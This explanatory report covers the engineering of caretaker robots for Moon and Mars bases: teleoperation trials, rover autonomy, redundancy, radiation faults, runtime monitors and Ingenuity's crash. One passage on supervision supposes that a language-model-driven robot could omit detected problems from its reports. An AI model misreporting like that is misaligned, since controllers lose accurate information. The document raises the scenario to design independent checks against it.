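DLR and ESA built that choice into the next experiment, Surface Avatar, which ran from 2022 to July 2025. Astronauts could give Justin a task or take over its right arm with a force-feedback device. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with handing over control. At first, the robot's hand jumped to match the operator's gripper when direct control began, which could have made it drop what it was holding. In the later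 version, the hand stays still until the operator's gripper passes through the same position. It also locks around a held object until the operator deliberately releases it.

To drive Justin, the astronaut moves a virtual copy of it on the screen. The copy responds at once, and the real robot follows. Justin slows down when the four cameras in its base detect a nearby obstacle, because an operator with a narrow view and a delayed picture might not notice it in time.

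The experiment also showed how slow direct control can be. In July 2024, two astronauts each steered Bert, a small four-legged DLR robot, to some loose screws and tried to pick one up with a magnet on its arm. *Toward Space Exploration on Legs*, by Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues, reports that finding and reaching the screws took about 10 minutes and picking up a single screw took the remaining 15. After a movement, the picture could take up to two seconds to settle, on top of the 0.8-second signal delay. Together these delays come close to the round-trip signal delay between Earth and the Moon, so the task gives a rough idea of steering a lunar robot from Earth. A better arm would have helped, since the magnet worked only when it came down almost straight onto the screw.

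In the last and most demanding session, on 24 July 2025, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes how Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, searched for sample containers and brought them to a handover point without being steered. It missed one container, detected the failed grasp, tried again and succeeded. Kim combined preset commands and direct control to have Justin carry the containers to a lander.

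A wheeled rover then carried Bert to a cave, where Kim used the rover's arm to move a boulder out of the way and lower Bert to the ground. The team on Earth had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs. Kim had the robot try different ways of walking and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that Kim finished everything, including the optional tasks, in two and a half hours.

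A supervisor on Earth could not coach a robot on Mars like that, because each rating would take at least six minutes. The robot would have to score its own attempts. Bert has done something similar. After engineers added the arm, which weighed a quarter as much as the rest of the robot, Bert learned new gaits in under half an hour using only its own sensors and computer. But Bert is small, and its springs protect it from knocks. A humanoid as heavy as Valkyrie could not safely learn by falling over inside a habitat.

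The astronauts completed every task in the six sessions that Bauer and colleagues cover. This is encouraging for the method, but the sessions were short and engineers had prepared the rooms. The robot, Justin, found objects by reading printed markers on them, similar to the barcodes that would help a caretaker in a lunar base. Its software was not yet qualified for space.

Astronauts would seldom be close enough to command a caretaker robot, because it would work mainly while the crew was away. NASA has also cancelled Gateway, the station from which astronauts might have commanded robots on the Moon. A crew waiting in Mars orbit before landing could command robots on the surface to prepare a base, but people on Earth would have to supervise the robots during the months before the crew arrived.

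### Driving on Mars and in the desert

Mars rovers have operated under the full communication delay for decades. The most capable, Perseverance, landed in 2021. Engineers send it a plan, usually for a day or more. As it drives, its navigation software builds a map from camera images and picks a path around rocks.

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover's software assessed 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year, almost two Earth years. The longest stretch without a human review was about 700 metres. This is strong evidence that people can leave decisions to a robot for hours on another planet. But Perseverance can stop whenever it is unsure, and stopping usually only delays it. A humanoid that is halfway through a step or holding an open hose may not be able to stop safely.

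In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also gave AI part of the work that people on Earth do for the Perseverance rover. Planners normally study images and mark points for the rover to drive through. For two drives, Anthropic's Claude models chose the points from orbital images and terrain data. JPL engineers checked the resulting commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

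The AI models did not run on the rover, so they did not reduce the signal delay. They could shorten the time people take to decide, which often matters more. If engineers take eight hours to plan a repair on Mars, halving that time saves four hours, while a signal's longest round trip is only 44 minutes. The saving disappears if checking the AI's plan takes as long as making one without it.

JPL has tested longer drives with ERNEST, a four-wheeled prototype 1.2 metres long. In March 2026 the rover covered about 26 kilometres of Californian desert in 37 hours of driving over seven days. NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) gives its top speed as 1 kilometre per hour, about ten times that of the current Mars rovers. The team drove it by day, at night, and at dusk and dawn, when long shadows resemble those near the lunar poles.

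Engineers walked behind the rover and intervened as little as possible. NASA JPL does not say how often they intervened or why, which would be the most useful information for a mission. An engineer in the desert can free a stuck wheel in minutes, but the same problem on Mars could delay the mission by days or end it.

ERNEST can also lift its wheels and climb over obstacles, using a policy learned in simulation. It has done this on separate obstacle courses, but in June 2026 the team was only starting to combine the skill with long-range navigation. The desert drive therefore tested how well the rover finds a route over long distances, but not whether it can judge for itself when an obstacle is worth climbing.

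### What supervisors cannot see

A supervisor on Earth judges the work from a small set of data that somebody has to choose. SUPVIS Justin's designers left out most of the robot's technical readings and relied on video. This made the tablet easy to use, but the astronauts asked for a wider view or a camera that could turn further. With Bert, they depended heavily on cameras on other robots or a tower, because the video from Bert's arm camera blurred when it walked.

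An empty base should have fixed cameras where the robot will do its most dangerous work. They would show, for example, whether the robot's foot is resting on a pipe that its own cameras cannot see.

Some of the data are the robot's estimates. Bert's screen gave the distance between its magnet and the ground, which the robot calculated from its joint angles, so a faulty joint sensor would make the distance wrong. Justin's screen let astronauts check the robot's estimates by drawing each object's outline at its estimated position over the live video. If the outline of a solar panel appeared beside the real panel, the astronaut knew that the robot needed recalibrating before it reached out.

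That check works because the supervisor receives the video and the robot's belief together. A supervisor who receives one photograph a day may have to rely on a written report. Spot recovered from its missed grasp because it detected the failure. If it had not, it would have reported that the container was on its way.

A robot that uses a language model to plan its work and write its reports could also leave out problems it had detected. If it reported closing a valve without mentioning that the handle had stuck just before the end, controllers might approve the next step and drain the cooling loop.

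Controllers could require the robot to report the final angle of the handle, the greatest force it used and anything it tried that did not work. They should also check the result with equipment that the robot does not control. A reading from a position sensor on the valve or a flow meter in the pipe takes only a few bytes, so even the slowest link can carry it. If the robot closes and photographs the wrong valve, the photograph may seem to support its report, but the flow meter will show that coolant is still moving.

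## Building a body and computers that tolerate faults

Controllers on Earth can tell a robot to retry a failed grasp, but they cannot replace a burnt-out motor. Designers therefore have to decide before launch which parts need a backup, which the robot can swap for spares and which it can manage without.

Robonaut 2, the best-documented example, worked beside astronauts on the International Space Station, so its designers added backups mainly to make sure it would stop before it hurt anyone. A caretaker robot also needs backups that keep it working after a fault.

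### Backups inside a humanoid

Robonaut 2 could detect an unwanted push in two ways. Force sensors in its shoulders measured the load on the arm, while sensors in each joint measured the torque there. In *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station*, Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues report tests in which each method kept working when the other failed. Sensors of different kinds are less likely to be wrong at the same time, whereas two identical sensors in a cold wrist might drift by the same amount and give the same false reading.

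The motor controllers in the robot's legs sent their data along two separate lines to two computers, which checked each other's calculations. The controllers' own processors worked in lock-step, meaning two copies of a processor ran the same instructions and a circuit compared the results. A mismatch shows that an error occurred, but not which copy is right.

It is harder to decide whether a robot's joints should have brakes. Robonaut 2's arm joints have brakes that clamp when the power fails, so the arms stay where they are. Its designers left brakes out of the legs because holding them open would drain the battery, and because astronauts in an emergency had to be able to push the robot out of a hatch. At an empty base, no crew would need to get past the robot, and on the Moon or Mars an unpowered leg may fold under the robot's weight. Leg brakes would therefore be more useful there, although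 a robot that locks every joint in mid-step will still topple.

Power isolation keeps a fault in one part from spreading through the wiring. If a wrist motor short-circuits, a fuse or electronic switch should cut off the wrist and leave the computers running. The battery that Ahlstrom and colleagues designed, which NASA later cancelled, had at least three ways to disconnect itself for each hazard, such as overheating. Disconnecting the only battery prevents a fire but also shuts down the robot, so a caretaker robot would need a second battery, or one divided into sections that can each power it alone.

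Designers cannot duplicate every part of a humanoid robot. Robonaut 2's upper body alone has 50 motor units and more than 350 sensors. A second motor weighing 1 kilogram, placed in a wrist 60 centimetres from the shoulder, would add about 2.2 newton-metres to the torque on the shoulder on Mars and 5.9 during tests on Earth. The shoulder would then need a stronger motor, which the waist and legs would have to carry, and the robot would need a bigger battery. Lower gravity reduces the weight of the extra motor but not the torque needed to start and stop the arm.

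Space and wiring are just as limited. Cables to the hand run through the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and bend whenever these joints move. Each extra cable takes up room and can itself break. Ahlstrom and colleagues listed more space for cables as one benefit of leaving out the leg brakes.

It makes more sense to duplicate small sensors and the torso computers, and to carry spare motors and limbs in storage. Twelve of the 14 motor assemblies in Robonaut 2's legs are identical, so one spare could replace any of them, but a design flaw would affect all twelve.

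Good connectors make a spare easier to fit. Robonaut 2's torso has a connector that joins the electrical lines to the legs without anyone guiding the plugs by hand, but astronauts still installed the legs. A caretaker robot might replace one arm using the other, but to replace a leg it would need a cradle to hold it up and probably a second robot to do the work.

### Working on with a lost joint

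Until a damaged limb is replaced, the robot has to make do with it, and how well it can depends on how the joint failed. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes a joint that has locked, for example because a gear broke, from one that has lost power and swings freely. A locked knee can still bear weight, but a limp one folds. A working brake can lock a limp joint, which is another reason to fit brakes in a caretaker's legs.

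A robot arm can often keep working after one joint fails. Six joints are enough to put a hand at any position and angle within reach, and arms such as Valkyrie's have seven. If the elbow locks at a useful angle, the hand can still get to many places, though not all.

Most of the evidence on leg faults comes from four-legged robots, which still have three legs to stand on after losing one. A humanoid would have only one. In experiments on gait timing, researchers cut all power to a joint of a moving 68-kilogram robot to test a learned policy that adapts its steps. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes separate learned policies for different failures, including the loss of both hind legs, and compares them with a single policy.

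The evidence for humanoids is weaker. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid with weakened or stiffened hips, knees and ankles, using a program that corrected its movements as errors appeared. The program helped with mild and moderate faults but reached its limits with severe ones. It is useful against gradual wear, but the simulation does not show that a real humanoid could walk after a knee motor failed.

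A failed leg motor limits where a robot's arm can work, even if the robot can still balance, because the robot leans and shifts its body to extend its reach (*FT-WBC*, 2026). Mission planners could decide in advance which tasks to allow after each kind of joint failure. With a locked elbow, a caretaker robot might still carry bags and inspect panels, but should probably not open the main coolant loop.

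### Voting among three computers

A robot's computers are easier to duplicate than its knees. Engineers can install three computers that all do the same calculation, along with a circuit called a voter that passes on any answer given by at least two of them.

Suppose each computer has a probability *r* of working throughout the mission, and they fail independently. The chance that all three work is *r*³. The chance that exactly two work is 3*r*²(1 − *r*), because any one of the three could be the failed one. Adding these gives the reliability of the group:

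*R* = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

If one computer's reliability *r* is 0.95, the reliability *R* of three computers that vote is about 0.993, so voting cuts the risk of failure from 5% to 0.7%. If *r* is 0.40, *R* is only 0.352, which is worse than using one computer. The group needs at least two of its three computers to keep working, and when each computer is more likely to fail than to last, that is less likely than a single computer lasting.

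On a long mission, *r* falls steadily unless something repairs the computers. The table assumes that each computer has a 95% chance of lasting three months and a constant failure rate.

| Time without repair | One computer still works | Three with voting still work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| 1 year | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 2 years | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 3.4 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 years | 0.40 | 0.352 |

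Voting among three computers helps most early on, and after 3.4 years it makes the system less reliable than a single computer. One remedy is to retire one of the two surviving computers after the first permanent failure and rely on the other. At 4.5 years, this would raise the chance that the system still works from 0.352 to about 0.57. However, nothing would then catch a wrong answer from the last computer.

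Repair also preserves the advantage of having several computers vote. If a flipped bit crashes a computer, a restart can return it to the vote. Over several years, voting therefore copes better with temporary errors than with parts that wear out.

The formula does not hold when one cause can stop all three computers. If the power supply they share has a 2% chance of failing, the group's reliability falls from 0.993 to 0.973, and most of the risk comes from the supply. Raising *r* from 0.95 to 0.99 would then lift the group's reliability only to about 0.98. The voter and the software are also shared. If all three computers run the same faulty program, they produce the same wrong answer and the voter accepts it.

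### The missing wire in Robonaut 2

A shared electrical fault ended Robonaut 2's operations in space. In 2014, astronauts gave the robot climbing legs and replaced its two processors with three much faster ones. According to *Robonaut's Return to ISS* (Rogers, 2019), NASA's safety panel approved the upgraded robot's safety system as able to tolerate two faults.

The first checks went well, but then the processors stopped responding during a software update. Restarting them helped, but they ran for less time after each restart and eventually would not start.

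Six crew members spent ten sessions on the problem. They replaced circuit cards and processors, took electrical measurements and tried to bypass a cable that engineers suspected. Julia Badger, who managed the project, said in *Robonaut Returns to Earth for Repairs After Seven Years on Space Station* (2018) that each round of debugging had caused more damage, although the cause became clearer as the symptoms grew more constant.

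The measurements suggested that a cable carrying current back from the computers' 24-volt supply had degraded. Engineers proposed sending up a bypass cable, but the station's managers decided to bring the robot home for a proper repair, as SpaceNews reported. Astronauts packed it in February 2018, and it returned to Earth in May.

Engineers confirmed the cause within days. The robot lacked the wire that should have carried current from the computer housing back to its source. The current returned instead through conductors too small for it, a path engineers call a sneak circuit. The fault had been there since NASA first developed the robot, but the old processors drew little enough power that these conductors could handle the current. The new processors drew more, and a connector in the robot's backpack overheated and broke the circuit. Heating rises with the square of the current, so even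 a modest upgrade can overload a wire that has worked for years.

The three processors gave no protection because they all depended on the same return path. The approved safety system did not prevent the failure either. Such a system has to keep a faulty robot from hurting anyone, and a robot that will not start can meet that requirement.

The repair took about eight months, Badger said in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA's Robonaut to Return to Space Station With Legs Attached*. Some of the robot's documentation was out of date, and NASA had built the matching unit for certification tests only after the original had flown. Engineers checked the electrical systems of both units and found three more potential sneak circuits.

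Robonaut 2 never returned to the station. NASA hoped to launch it in late 2019, but other cargo, including a new toilet, took priority and the agency gave up. According to *NASA's Robonaut-2 reunited with its ride into space at Smithsonian*, the robot went on display at the Smithsonian in October 2024, on loan for at least four years. NASA could recall it, but the museum's curator thought it was unlikely to fly again.

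At Mars, the same fault would probably have disabled the robot permanently. Controllers would have tried restarting it, and each restart could have damaged the connector further. Nobody could have measured the voltages by hand. Even if a bypass cable had arrived on a later launch, another robot would have had to install it. Rogers judged that the repair would have been very difficult even for the station's crew.

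Controllers might have saved the robot by running one processor instead of three, if its design allowed that and they had acted before the connector failed. But they would have needed to know where the current was going. A current sensor on each return path would help, as would testing the actual flight robot at full load before launch. Testing a supposedly identical robot on Earth could miss the fault if its wiring differs. Engineers should repeat the full-load test after any upgrade that draws more power.

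### Dust, cold and wear

Installed backups give little protection against dust, cold or wear, because these affect the backup as well as the original. Two cameras mounted side by side, for example, will both get dirty. Lunar dust is sharp because the Moon has no wind or water to round its grains, and it scratches lenses, cuts into seals and grinds down gears. Designers can reduce exposure by covering the joints and keeping an indoor robot away from the airlock.

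Cold changes the fit of moving parts. If an aluminium housing 10 centimetres wide cools from 20 °C to −180 °C, it shrinks by about 0.4 millimetres, roughly twice as much as a steel part of the same size. The difference can squeeze a bearing until it jams. Robonaut 2's designers changed the fit of several leg joint parts, partly to cope with a wider temperature range. They also replaced a plastic disk in the position sensors with a metal one. Heaters can protect joints outdoors, as long as the robot has power to run them.

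Joints wear with use. A legged caretaker that took 300,000 steps in 300 days would swing each knee about 150,000 times. A second motor that turned with the first would also wear, but a spare in a sealed box would still be nearly new. Engineers can test for wear by running sample joints on a rig for several times the planned number of movements, preferably in dust and at the expected temperatures.

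### What radiation does to electronics

Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere shield electronics on the ground from most of the charged particles that cross deep space. A particle that passes through a chip can cause a brief error or lasting damage.

| Effect | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | A stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, but the chip is unharmed | Correct the bit or reload the data |
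| Latch-up | The particle opens an unintended path through the chip, and a surge of current can burn it out | Cut the power quickly, then restart |
| Accumulated damage | Trapped charge builds up over months or years, and transistors leak current or stop switching properly | Choose a tougher chip or add shielding |

Ahlstrom and colleagues had all the electrical parts in Robonaut 2's legs tested to confirm that any errors caused by radiation would be detectable, harmless and temporary. Voting among three identical chips handles isolated bit flips well but is less useful against accumulated damage, because chips in the same housing receive about the same dose and age together.

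Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. It does not protect against calculation errors that occur after the data leave the memory.

### Bit flips in neural networks

A neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in memory. Suppose one weight is 5, stored in eight bits as 00000101. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 4, which rarely matters. If the first bit flips, it becomes −123 in the usual notation for signed numbers. The wrong weight affects every later calculation that uses it until the computer reloads the correct value. But an error in an intermediate result usually disappears when the network processes its next input.

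Neural networks have so many weights that random bit flips often do no harm. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 300 random flips left a simulated robot's performance intact, but a few flips in the most sensitive places made the robot fail.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied calculation errors in a software agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans the agent's work, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each action. The researchers focused on errors caused by running chips at low voltage, but their tests flipped bits at random, so the results also give an idea of what radiation might do. They repeated each trial at least 100 times.

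The planner's success rate collapsed at about two errors in every 100 million bits, while the controller kept working until about one in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times as high. The controller tolerates more errors partly because it chooses a new action at every step and can correct a bad one. The planner runs once for many actions, so one bad instruction can waste them all. The language model also contains a few unusually large numbers that it uses to rescale the others, which lets a single error spread.

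The controller was more fragile when the work needed precision. Errors did little harm while the Minecraft agent was looking for trees but could stop it from chopping one down. A caretaker robot is similarly vulnerable when it grips a valve, and it cannot always undo a mistake as the Minecraft agent can.

Xie and colleagues' simplest remedy is a circuit that replaces impossibly large results with zero, which added only 0.08% to the chip's area in their design. A caretaker could also work out each plan three times and compare the results. This would take more time but no extra hardware, and plans are seldom urgent. The language model would have to run without random variation, or correct plans might differ.

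In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a commercial computer board in a proton beam while it ran a network that sorted ten small pictures into categories. The program stopped seven times. Two stops needed only a program restart, and four needed a reboot or reset. The seventh time, the board recovered after the team had both stopped the beam and cut the power.

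The network twice kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten test pictures showed a bird. The answers still arrived every 23 or 24 milliseconds, and neither the operating system nor the power readings showed anything wrong. The episode ended only when the test procedure reloaded the system on schedule.

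The network took about 0.9 seconds to give those 39 answers, and during that time it could no longer tell one picture from another. A hand it was guiding at 5 centimetres per second would have travelled 4.5 centimetres. Checking that the program is still running would not catch this fault, but testing the network every few frames with a picture whose answer is known might.

All nine events began under a wide beam that covered the main processor, the memory chip and other parts of the board, rather than under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. This suggests that shielding the processor alone would not be enough. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because the wide-beam tests were run after the board had already absorbed radiation.

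The test also delivered as many protons in about an hour as cosmic rays in deep space would in centuries, although a severe solar storm could deliver a sizeable fraction of that number in days. The test did not cover the heavier particles in cosmic rays, which do more damage. It is therefore better evidence of how such a board fails than of how often it would fail on a mission.

Few teams have tested the obvious protection against radiation, which is to run three copies of the network's circuits and regularly rewrite the memory that configures them. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviews 47 papers, 15 of which discuss radiation. Only one research group had combined these two measures, tested them in a radiation beam and reported a failure rate. The protection can slow the network and use more power.

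### Choosing a processor

Designers can reduce radiation errors by using a hardened processor, whose circuits and materials resist radiation. Hardened chips have usually been many years behind commercial ones in speed. NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing project aims to close much of that gap. In 2022, JPL chose the company Microchip to develop the project's processor under a $50 million contract.

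JPL began testing the chip in February 2026 with radiation, heat, cold and shocks. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that it worked as designed and ran at about 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. The original goal was up to 100 times. On 27 October, Microchip announced further results, including a successful latch-up test. EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026) reports that the chip's system controller had no uncorrected errors and needed no outside reset in the radiation tests completed so far. The chip still has to qualify for spaceflight, and NASA has given no date.

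Microchip's *PIC64 HPSC Series* lists a radiation-hardened version for deep space and a cheaper radiation-tolerant version for low Earth orbit. The hardened version is limited to 100,000 rads of accumulated dose and the tolerant version to 50,000. This difference hardly matters on Mars. The Curiosity rover has measured roughly 8 rads a year there, so neither chip would reach its limit in the robot's lifetime. Resistance to latch-up matters more, because a single particle can cause it and destroy a chip on its first day. The hardened version withstood particles that deposit nearly twice as much energy along their path as those the tolerant version withstood.

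Commercial designs are also moving into space. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) describes a chip for the US government, based on one of Intel's PC processors, that can do up to 75 trillion operations a second. A caretaker could use that speed, since Xie and colleagues' planner needs about 5.3 trillion multiplications per plan, each followed by an addition.

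Walking needs far less computing. A learned walking policy with a million weights that runs 50 times a second does about 50 million multiplications a second, which the new hardened processor should handle easily. But the computer also has to keep running while the robot walks. Memon and colleagues' board took about a minute to restart, which is far longer than a fall takes.

The caretaker could therefore have both kinds of processor, as Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* recommends for spacecraft. The hardened one would control balance, contact forces and power, and the faster one would interpret images and plan repairs. If the faster processor crashed, the robot could stand still until that processor restarted. Each would need its own power supply and return wire, so that a fault like Robonaut 2's could not stop both.

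## Detecting faults and responding safely

A backup is useful only if the robot detects that the original part has failed and switches over in time. Engineers divide this work into detection, diagnosis, isolation and recovery. Suppose the force sensor in a caretaker robot's wrist reads 40 newtons while the hand is carrying a pump across a room. The robot first detects that the reading is higher than this movement should produce. It then diagnoses whether the hand has hit something or the sensor is faulty. If the sensor is faulty, the robot isolates it by ignoring its readings, so that the error cannot reach the program that moves the arm. To recover, the robot estimates the force from its arm joints instead, and either finishes the job or puts the pump down.

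All of this has to happen within the time to effect. If that is too short for a diagnosis, the robot has to stop first and look for the cause afterwards, so it needs a safe way to stop.

### Stopping without falling

When a fault forces them to stop work, most spacecraft enter safe mode. They break off their scientific work, turn their solar panels towards the Sun, point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. They can wait for days because they keep coasting along their path without help. Entering safe mode during a landing, or during the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit, would lose the mission, so engineers program spacecraft to carry on through most faults during these manoeuvres.

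A walking humanoid has a similar problem at every step, since it can fall whether it loses power or locks its joints. Even if it stays upright, it may block a hatch or leave a heavy load hanging over a coolant line.

Robonaut 2 floated, so it was in no danger of falling. Ahlstrom and colleagues describe grippers on its legs that lock around a handrail and stay locked without power, so the robot could shut down without drifting away. An astronaut who needed to get past could bump the robot on purpose, and it would cut power to its motors, leaving the legs free to move. On the Moon, the same response to a bump could make an accident worse, because a robot that stumbled against a shelf would lose motor power just when it needed to catch its balance.

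A caretaker on the Moon or Mars therefore needs several responses, from mild to drastic.

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A reading is doubtful, or people or fragile equipment are close | The robot is in mid-step and tips over before its foot lands |
| Pause | The problem may clear, or diagnosis needs a few seconds | The robot is off balance, in a hatch or pressing on something |
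| Put down the load | An arm is weakening, or the wait will be long | There is no clear surface, or the part is half connected |
| Brace or sit | Balance is doubtful, or the battery is low | A leg has failed, or there is nothing strong to hold |
| Disconnect power | A battery is overheating, or a motor will not stop | The robot is standing, or its hand is holding a hose in place |

Slowing down reduces the damage from a collision, since halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. NASA gave Robonaut 2 a slower mode for work with tools, in case the robot dropped one or hit something. If a learned controller may be at fault, the robot can also switch to a simpler one.

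A robot holding a load cannot pause indefinitely. A 20-kilogram pump weighs about 32 newtons on the Moon and 74 on Mars, and an arm without brakes has to keep its motors powered to hold it. The motors warm up and drain the battery while people on Earth decide what to do. A sensible rule would give each pause a time limit, after which the robot puts down the load and sits.

The robot can respond to a fault in several steps if it has time. If an overheating battery takes ten minutes to become dangerous, the robot can put down the pump, sit and then disconnect the battery. A runaway wrist motor leaves only a fraction of a second to respond, so the robot should cut power to the wrist alone and use the rest of its body to stop safely.

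Sometimes finishing the current step is safest. A robot that has just uncoupled a leaking hose should probably cap it before pausing. Engineers can plan for this by listing the safe states the robot can still reach from each step of a repair. If a step leaves the robot with none, they should change the step or require approval from Earth before the robot begins it.

### Robonaut 2's knee sensors

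Stopping for the wrong reason causes problems, and Robonaut 2 did so because of a fault in its knee sensors. The motor in each knee moves the leg through a spring, as in many of Valkyrie's joints. The robot calculates the force by comparing readings from two position sensors, one on the motor's side of the spring and one on the leg's side.

Sometimes one of these sensors started up with a reading about 2.1 radians (120 degrees) wrong. The control software treated this as a badly twisted spring and a dangerous force, so the robot froze. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* (Kempa, Zhang and colleagues) reports that the robot could not move again until ground controllers had found the cause. *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* (Kempa, 2019) calls the waiting robot "an obstacle instead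 of an asset" and adds that operators' time was scarce and expensive.

The false reading was well beyond the joint's mechanical stop, but the software did not treat it as an error. A check for impossible angles would have shown that a sensor was wrong. The robot would still have needed to identify which one, because if it ignored the good sensor, it could press against an astronaut or a hatch without detecting the force.

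Kempa and colleagues tackled this with a runtime monitor called R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit). NASA was not going to launch extra hardware for it, so the monitor had to fit into the unused part of a field-programmable gate array beside the knee, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading new data. The chip also helped to control the joint, so the monitor had to run without slowing it down. The existing version of R2U2 was too big, so the team redesigned it.

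R2U2 first turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements, such as "the two position sensors differ by more than 1 radian". It then evaluates rules that combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and time limits. A rule might require a statement to stay true for the next three checks, or a valve to close within 50 checks of a command. The rules are written in mission-time linear temporal logic.

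The time limits make the rules practical to check. If a rule required only that the valve close "eventually", the monitor could never report a violation, because the valve might still close later. With a limit of 50 checks, at ten checks a second, the monitor can report a violation after five seconds. Engineers can also calculate beforehand how much memory the monitor needs, since it never has to store results indefinitely.

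At first, the team had no recording of the knee fault, so they wrote a rule from experts' descriptions. The rule relied on a third sensor, an encoder that tracks the motor's rotation. If the two position sensors differed by more than 1 radian, the monitor would flag as faulty the one that differed from the encoder by more than 0.01 radian. The disagreement had to last several checks, to avoid false alarms.

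Then a Robonaut 2 on Earth developed the same fault. A position sensor's reading jumped as expected 43 seconds into the recording, but the encoder's reading jumped too, to 998 radians, or about 159 full turns. Both position sensors now disagreed with the encoder, so comparing them with it could not show which was wrong. The rule depended on the unstated assumption that the encoder's reading would freeze during the fault.

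The team replaced it with a rule triggered by the encoder's jump. The rule divides the circle of possible readings into six sections of about 1 radian each. When the encoder goes out of range, the monitor compares the section of each position sensor's reading just before and just after, and identifies the sensor whose reading changed section as faulty. An error of 2.1 radians is about twice the width of a section, so it always moves the reading into a different one. The healthy sensor's reading should stay in the same section, because the fault occurs only when the robot switches on a parked joint.

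Adding the monitor raised the chip's logic use from 51.2% to 79.81% and its memory use from 2 to 27 of 32 blocks. The replacement rule needed 154 instructions, compared with 17 for the original, though reusing repeated calculations cut this to 100. Kempa and colleagues expect memory to be the main limit on such monitors.

In the final test, the team replayed recorded faults through real Robonaut 2 hardware on the ground. The monitor caught them and raised no false alarms during normal operation. The test showed that the monitor can recognise known faults on the robot's own electronics, but not how it would perform over months in space.

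### The cost of false alarms

Robonaut 2 had a problem with false alarms even before it had legs. Rogers, the project's deputy manager, lists "frequent false positives" among the lessons of its early work on the station. The safety checks also pushed its processors to their limits, and engineers needed approval from NASA's Safety Review Panel to change a threshold. Rogers still thinks the caution was justified at first, because no robot had previously worked uncaged inside a spacecraft.

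A monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can still stop a robot often. At 100 checks a second, a monitor makes 8.64 million checks a day. If one check in 10 million gives a false alarm, the robot stops about 0.86 times a day. If controllers needed four hours to clear each stop, the robot would spend about an eighth of its time waiting. If they needed a full day, as they might for a robot on Mars, it would wait nearly half the time. Limiting false stops to one every 300 days would require no more than one false alarm in 2.6 billion checks.

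This calculation covers a single monitor, but NASA's *ISS Mobility Upgrade* reports that the upgraded Robonaut 2's health checks covered more than 100 sensors and 30 software components. If each of those 130 items gave a false alarm once in 10 million checks, the robot would stop more than 100 times a day.

False alarms can also make people careless. If the robot stopped 300 times a year for nothing and once for a real danger, controllers might get used to restarting it without looking closely.

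Engineers can filter out brief errors by requiring several bad readings in a row. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings a second and electrical noise independently spoils one in a thousand. Acting on single readings would cause 8,640 false alarms a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row would reduce this to about one every four months and delay the response by only 0.02 seconds. This filter would not have helped with Robonaut 2's knee, because the sensor's error persisted and had to be diagnosed.

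For the version with legs, NASA removed unnecessary checks, refined the limits and switched from limiting speed to limiting momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed. Under a limit of 10 kilogram-metres per second, for example, a 5-kilogram forearm could move at 2 metres per second, while a 100-kilogram body could move at only 10 centimetres per second. A speed limit low enough for the whole body would have slowed the arm unnecessarily.

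NASA also introduced what Rogers calls "soft stops", in which the robot pauses before it declares a fault and cuts power to its motors. The pause means that a brief false reading need not shut the robot down, which would matter even more on a legged caretaker. However, a real fault can continue to do harm during the pause. Robonaut 2's electrical failure came soon after the upgrade, so there is little evidence from orbit of how well the changes worked.

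### Ingenuity's last flight

A robot that can no longer track its own movement may also be unable to stop safely. This probably happened to Ingenuity, the helicopter NASA sent to Mars with the Perseverance rover, when it crashed on its 72nd flight on 18 January 2024.

Ingenuity estimated its speed by adding up the accelerations it measured, so small errors in those measurements accumulated. On Mars, a tilt error of less than one degree can cause an acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared, which becomes a speed error of 0.6 metres per second after 12 seconds. To correct this drift, the helicopter photographed the ground 30 times a second and tracked pebbles and other features from one picture to the next.

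JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that on its last flight, a short vertical hop, Ingenuity rose to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features in the smooth sand below. The helicopter was on the ground by 32 seconds, too soon for anyone on Earth to have received a warning and replied.

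Investigators think Ingenuity landed on a steep slope while moving sideways too fast. It tipped so suddenly that bending forces snapped all four rotor blades. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, said in CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter* that none of the blades touched the ground. The data were limited, and SpaceNews reports that wear or hidden damage from the previous landing may have contributed.

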